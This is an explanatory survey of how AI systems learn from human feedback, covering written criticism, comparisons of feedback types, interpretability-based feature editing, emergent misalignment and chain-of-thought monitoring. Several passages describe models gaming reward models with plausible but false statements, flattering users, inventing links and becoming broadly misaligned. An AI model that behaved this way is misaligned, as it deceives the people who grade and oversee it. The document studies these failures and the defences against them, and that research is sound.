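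Training must use the criticism to change the system's behaviour. If the evaluator supplies a corrected version, the system can learn to imitate it, or the reward model can learn to score it above the original. Wu and colleagues had workers rewrite faulty answers as well as mark them. Corrections can take a long time, though. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes in an earlier project they cite, compared with about six for marking. An evaluator who can see that a cancer plan is flawed may also not know how to fix it.

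A language model can use criticism without a human correction. Developers can give it the original plan and the criticism, ask for a revision, and then train it to produce plans like the revision from the original request alone. A more detailed method trains the model to give each possible next word the same probability without the criticism in its input as it does with it. One sentence of criticism then affects thousands of words. As with labels from an AI judge, this training can't create information about the evaluator that wasn't in the criticism, but it can make much better use of what the model has already learned about suppliers.

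How well this works depends on the learner. Commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* disagreed about a similar case, whether a perfect chess book could let a beginner beat the world champion. One thought not, because a beginner told to capture towards the centre may not see the capture, and players often get worse after reading a chess book until the advice becomes familiar through practice. Another thought a good enough book might introduce a hundred new concepts as useful as "pressure", each making many positions easier to understand. Both points apply to written criticism. A language model that understands why companies sign contracts can apply the remark about the supplier to many other plans, but one that doesn't may only learn to avoid the word "supplier".

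### Six kinds of feedback compared

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, including robot locomotion and highway driving. They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then used each model to train a new system.

| Feedback | What the evaluator supplies | How the reward model uses it |
|---|---|---|
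| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour | Learns to predict the score |
| Comparison | Which of two stretches is better | Gives the better one a higher score |
| Demonstration | An example of expert behaviour | Scores it above random behaviour |
| Correction | An improved version of a stretch | Scores it above the original |
| Description | A value for a type of situation and action | Learns to predict the value |
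| Descriptive comparison | Which of two such types is better | Gives the better type a higher score |

Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally gave the best results, though demonstrations were best on a swimming task. On every task, at least one other kind of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Descriptions also worked well when the researchers added errors to the feedback.

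A computer generated all of this feedback from the tasks' true scoring rules or from expert systems. For the descriptions, it sorted situations and actions into 10,000 groups and reported the average true score in each. People rarely have such numbers to report, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions in practice would be difficult. They also gave each method about the same number of items, regardless of how much effort each item would take a person. A person might compare two clips in seconds but need training and special equipment to demonstrate how a robot should walk. The results show that other kinds of feedback can be at least as informative per item, but they don't show which kind makes the best use of an evaluator's time.

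Combining all six kinds of feedback had mixed results. Averaging their reward models matched the best single kind on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the six kinds did on average. Preliminary tests suggest that choosing a few complementary kinds works better than using all of them.

The study also found that a reward model's agreement with the true scores poorly predicted how well the trained system performed. On a humanoid robot task, a reward model learned from demonstrations trained a system to nearly expert level, even though the model's scores were only weakly related to the true ones. Testing a feedback format by how accurately its reward model predicts human judgments, as Collins and colleagues partly did, may therefore undervalue the format.

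### Wrong reasons and convincing steps

An explanation affects many plans at once, so a wrong one can do more harm than a wrong comparison. Suppose each of the ten criticisms that narrowed ten billion plans to one has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and that a wrong criticism rules out the good plan. The good plan would then remain only 35% of the time. One mistaken comparison among hundreds matters much less, because the reward model can fit the others.

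Evaluators may also judge whether a plan fails more reliably than why it fails. An experienced oncologist might correctly doubt a proposed trial but blame the dose when the real problem is the choice of patients. Developers can test a criticism by changing only the criticized part and asking an evaluator to compare the two versions. This is much quicker than reading a new plan because the versions share most of their text. If the revised version is no better, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete.

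A system can also learn to write steps that score well without being correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that process reward models only predict whether a step is correct, so a system can exploit their mistakes, as it can with any learned reward model. Suppose a reward model has learned that evaluators object when a supplier has no reason to agree. The system could then score well by adding "the supplier has expressed strong interest" to every plan, whether or not it is true. Feedback on each step gives the system more opportunities to find errors it can exploit.

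Some researchers therefore replace the learned judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives each operation a contract, which is a rule derived from the operation's declared input and output types. A program can check these rules exactly, without human labels. The paper also describes recent work that trains step judges with formal verification tools instead of human labels. Such checks work best where the rules are precise. A program can confirm that a step produces a budget with the right entries, but not that a supplier will accept the price. The paper notes that when a task involves a series of actions in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. Researchers then have to estimate this from what happens later, which brings back some of the difficulty that step labels were meant to avoid.

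A plan may fail even if every step is sound. Each purchase may be affordable while the total exceeds the budget, or two treatments that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Evaluators who mark individual steps still need to judge the complete plan.

### When a ranking is the better purchase

Criticism takes longer to give than a preference, so the choice depends partly on how long an output takes to read. Suppose that reading an output takes time h and writing a criticism takes time c. A pairwise comparison of new outputs takes 2h, ignoring the moment needed to choose, and a criticism of one output takes h + c. To supply as many useful bits per hour, the criticism must supply

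$$\frac{h + c}{2h}$$

times as many useful bits as the comparison:

| Reading time per output | Writing time | Useful bits needed for each one from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 15.5 |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 |
| 10 hours | 1 hour | 0.55 |

A ranking is often the better choice for two-second robot clips or short chatbot answers. When a plan takes ten hours to read, a criticism can supply fewer useful bits than a comparison but more per hour of the evaluator's time. An evaluator can also do both. After reading and criticising fourteen plans over 154 hours, they could rank them in about nine more.

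The ten-hour row rests on an argument about time that none of these experiments tested. People labeled steps in mathematics solutions for Lightman and colleagues and marked passages in short answers for Wu and colleagues. Neither study shows how accurately experts explain why a long plan fails, or how well a system would apply their explanations to other plans.

Rankings remain preferable when evaluators recognise quality but can't explain it. People could choose the more promising of two attempted backflips without knowing which joint the robot should have moved sooner, and the robot's learning algorithm couldn't have used a written explanation. Rankings are also preferable when the evidence gives only an order. A laboratory test may show that one drug shrinks tumours more than another before anyone knows why, and asking evaluators for a reason then would mostly produce guesses.

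## Feedback on how the system produced an output

The mechanistic feedback that made habryka more hopeful could also be about the system. Besides asking whether a plan's mechanism would work, an evaluator can ask what led the system to write the plan or score it highly. A reward model might favour a plan because its trial is well designed or only because the plan is long, and the rankings it learned from may fit both explanations.

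### Two rules that give the same ranking

Suppose a reward model scores plans for cancer trials, and evaluators rank the plans by how much longer patients would live. In the training data, better plans happen to be longer:

| Plan | Months of life gained | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 9 | 40 |
| B (training) | 6 | 30 |
| C (training) | 4 | 20 |
| D (training) | 1 | 10 |
| E (new) | 8 | 12 |
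| F (new) | 2 | 50 |

A reward model could reproduce the evaluators' ranking of A to D by estimating the months gained or by counting pages. Both rules predict the ranking, so its 4.6 label bits give no evidence about which rule is right. Ranking the same four plans a thousand more times wouldn't help. The rules disagree only on the new plans, where estimating the months gained ranks E higher and counting pages ranks F higher.

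One comparison of E with F would distinguish the two rules, so ordinary feedback is enough in principle. But someone has to think of making it. Active selection will find it only if the system has already written plans like E and F and both rules are still candidates. A person who could look inside the reward model and see that it counts pages could object without seeing E or F.

Real systems do learn rules like this. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI researchers should study how models change during training, describes models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They did well on standard tests by relying on grammatical shortcuts, which failed under controlled testing. The problem may be harder with human feedback. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) cites the concern that what an overseer approves of and what is actually desirable could predict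 training rewards equally well.

### Finding something a person can judge

As a neural network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. People can't interpret these directly, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns in the activations that grow stronger when a particular concept is present.

The simplest method starts with a concept someone has already named. Researchers collect responses that show a trait, such as flattery, and others that don't, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first:

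$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind for character traits. According to Lambert, a program can extract one with no human input beyond a written description of the trait. Adding the vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, subtracting it weakens the trait, and measuring how far the activations point along it shows when the trait is present. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled examples, can also read a concept from the activations.

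Neither method helps someone who doesn't know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does, because it learns its own set of directions from unlabelled text. It approximates each list of activations x as a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Here b is a constant, each $v_i$ is a direction, usually called a feature, and $f_i$ measures how active that feature is. Most of the $f_i$ are zero for a given piece of text, so only a few features need explaining at a time. To work out what a feature represents, a person reads the passages that activate it most and checks which words become more or less likely when the researchers remove it.

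### Gender or profession?

Marks and colleagues used this method on a real version of the two-rules problem. They trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier mostly learned gender, and on a balanced set of biographies its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time.

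The researchers then identified 67 features that influenced the classifier's answers and inspected each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promote words associated with women, and switched off all 55.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
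| Trained on balanced labels instead | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one the classifier got right least often, out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The edited classifier was retrained on the original data, without a single labelled example of a female professor or a male nurse, yet it came close to a classifier trained on all four groups. Someone who suspected that the classifier relied on gender could have collected the missing labels, but inspecting features doesn't require anyone to suspect this first.

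The same procedure failed with individual neurons, the network's basic units, because the researchers could interpret hardly any of them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, and used a language model instead of a person to judge the features. Removing features again made a biased classifier more accurate.

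### The bits in one decision

A decision to keep or remove a feature has one label bit, so 67 decisions have 67 label bits. They probably supplied fewer useful bits, because most of the answers were the same. A learner that expected 82% of the features to be irrelevant, but didn't know which ones, would gain at most 0.68 bits per decision, or about 45 bits in total.

That is still a lot for the time involved. If each feature took five minutes to inspect, which is a guess, all 67 would take under six hours and supply 12 label bits per hour. Comparing two new plans that each take ten hours to read supplies 0.05 bits per hour. Inspecting features is faster because the person reads short passages that activate a feature, however long the system's outputs are.

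Some features are even quicker to judge. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) asked crowdworkers whether sets of images that strongly activated a feature shared a pattern, and whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. Five people did each task, at $0.07 per task. But an oncologist might need much longer to recognise a feature that responds to weak trial designs than a crowdworker needs to recognise one that responds to grass.

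One decision can affect many outputs because the system uses the same feature in all of them. If a feature is active in 1% of outputs, removing it changes about 10,000 outputs in a million. The person has still supplied only one bit, and the network determines which outputs change. This resembles Wentworth's password example, in which a short message had a large effect because the system already contained everything else it needed.

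However, these bits specify a choice among edited versions of one system, so 67 of them don't guarantee a plan as rare as one in ten billion. Removing the page-counting rule would stop the reward model from favouring long plans, but it wouldn't make the model any better at identifying an effective treatment.

### Changing what a model learns

Marks and colleagues removed features from a classifier that had already learned the wrong rule. Other researchers use features to change what a model learns during training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe several ways to do this using the standard formula for training that penalises drift from the original model:

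$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$\pi_0$ gives the original model's probability of writing output y in response to request x, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The trained model, $\pi^*$, makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. If the reward favours an unwanted concept, developers can use reward shaping, which means measuring how strongly each output expresses the concept (s) and subtracting λs from its reward. This makes the output less likely, relative to others, by a factor of $e^{\lambda s/\beta}$. If λs/β is 2, for example, that factor is about 7.4. The same correction applies wherever the concept appears.

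Developers can also intervene in the model's activations during training. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It removes a concept's direction from the activations, which should push the model to learn the task without using that concept. Preventative steering, which uses persona vectors, instead adds an unwanted trait to the activations, so that the model can fit examples showing the trait without strengthening it in its own parameters. Developers stop adding the trait when they use the model.

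Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared preventative steering with a method of their own. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task starts to behave badly in general. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0% to 40%. To find out why, they looked for features that made the original model misbehave when strengthened and made the misaligned one behave better when weakened. An automatic search through more than 60,000 features produced a set of 20. They then repeated the training with a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than it did in the original model. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

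$$\lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\ z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature k.

This cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task, which was to give bad advice, fell by about 4%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better balance between safety and task performance than with preventative steering. But misalignment gradually returned when training continued for longer, and their evidence suggests the model had begun to use other features.

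Specifying 20 features out of 60,000 takes about 256 bits, slightly more than the 208-bit update that improved Qwen's mathematics. People supplied almost none of those bits, because a program found the features by testing them on 44 prompts and another language model judged the answers. The result shows that a short list of features can change behaviour across many topics, but not that a person could have written the list.

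### Checking what a preference dataset teaches

Bhalla and colleagues gave people a larger role in their study of Dolci, an open dataset for training language models that pairs preferred responses with rejected ones. Their software groups sparse-autoencoder features into concepts, finds the concepts that differ between preferred and rejected responses, and shows a person examples. The person can then decide whether a model should learn each concept, instead of judging one pair at a time.

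The differences the software found across the dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed when Llama-3.1-8B trained on the data. For concepts that appeared only with particular kinds of request, the figure was 58%. The software also showed that some of the pairs taught models to comply with unsafe requests. Reward shaping could reverse this. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

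Other behaviours were harder to separate. Discouraging one formatting habit, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as tables and emojis. The researchers also targeted four behaviours that depended on the request, including flattering users who asked about physics. All four declined on average, but only the decline in inventing web links on sensitive topics was statistically reliable. Making a model more playful was easy, though its general abilities declined as the intervention grew stronger.

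A developer could use this kind of audit to get more use out of a small set of rankings. If evaluators had ranked fourteen ten-hour plans, a person could check which concepts separated the high-ranked plans from the low-ranked ones and tell the learner to ignore irrelevant concepts, such as page count. But with only fourteen plans, many concepts would separate them by chance, so the person would probably have to reject a long list of coincidences.

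### Using features as rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal features as the reward to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims using web searches, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. During reinforcement learning, Gemma reconsidered the claims that the probes flagged and could keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, so Gemini didn't have to check every attempt. Gemini supplied the labels used to train the probes, and people audited them.

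The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections fixing the flagged claims. False claims fell by roughly 31% when the researchers gave the untrained model the same probes and inserted its corrections, so much of the benefit didn't depend on reinforcement learning.

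Side effects were small on most measures. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before, and most benchmark scores barely changed. However, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text break down. Gemini also graded the final results, so the 58% partly reflects how well the system learned Gemini's standards.

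Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout. The probes also drew on information that Gemma couldn't express when asked. Using probes to choose the best of 256 corrections gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's written grades.

This could matter a lot for outputs that take ten hours to judge. Probes are simple and start from features the model already has, so Prasad and colleagues expect them to learn from relatively few labels. If 500 expert verdicts were enough to train a probe to recognize sound trial plans, collecting them would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, and the probe could then score millions of plans. But 500 is only an illustration, and a false statement about history is probably much easier to detect in a model's activations than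 a flaw in a drug trial.

### Wrong labels and missing features

The person inspecting a feature may misunderstand it. *Position* describes research on BERT, an early language model, in which neurons and directions seemed to represent simple concepts, but their apparent meanings partly reflected the narrow datasets the researchers had used to inspect them. The paper recommends testing an interpretation on new cases where the competing shortcuts fail. For the page-counting rule, that means building plans like E and F. Testing a suspected feature this way is easier than finding the shortcut without knowing what to look for, but it brings back some of the evaluation work. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as still a significant challenge for methods that look inside models.

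As with written criticisms, errors add up. A person with an independent 5% chance of misjudging each of 67 features has only a 3% chance of getting them all right. Retraining may undo some of the effects of a mistake, but only if the training data reveal it.

The set of features can also be incomplete. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations. A single concept may also be split across several features, so removing one leaves the others. More fundamentally, inspection can reveal only what the system represents. If the system never assessed whether a supplier has a reason to cooperate, it may have no feature for that question, and an evaluator would learn more from reading the plan.

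Training against an internal signal can also make that signal a less trustworthy guide to what the system is doing.

Developers have a similar concern about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. People can read this reasoning for clues to how the model reached its answer. OpenAI tries to keep the automated graders used in reinforcement learning from seeing it, but this is difficult in practice. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the independent AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's finding that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement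 learning run continues.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning, though it bases this on two measures it describes as imperfect. If so, evaluators would have to rely more on activations to judge how a system reached its answer.

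### How much of the doubt remains

Habryka doubted that anyone would work out how to give mechanistic feedback when each evaluation takes ten hours. Researchers have since shown that people can give feedback on a system's computation. In the biography experiment, a person's judgments about 67 features corrected a mistake that no number of extra labels for male professors and female nurses could have fixed. Companies have also begun to use such methods on their most advanced models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, whose researchers wrote *Anatomy of Post-Training* and *Features as Rewards*. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training.

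Most of the doubt remains for ten-hour plans. The clearest result from human judgment involved a very small model and a choice between two professions. In the larger experiments, AI judges supplied most of the labels, and no experiment had experts judge the features behind a long plan. Bhalla and colleagues also had the most trouble with behaviours that depended on the request, and whether a step in a trial is sound depends heavily on the disease and the patients. It now looks feasible to discover that a reward model relies on page count, but finding a feature that means "this treatment would work" requires a model that can already distinguish treatments that work from those that don't.
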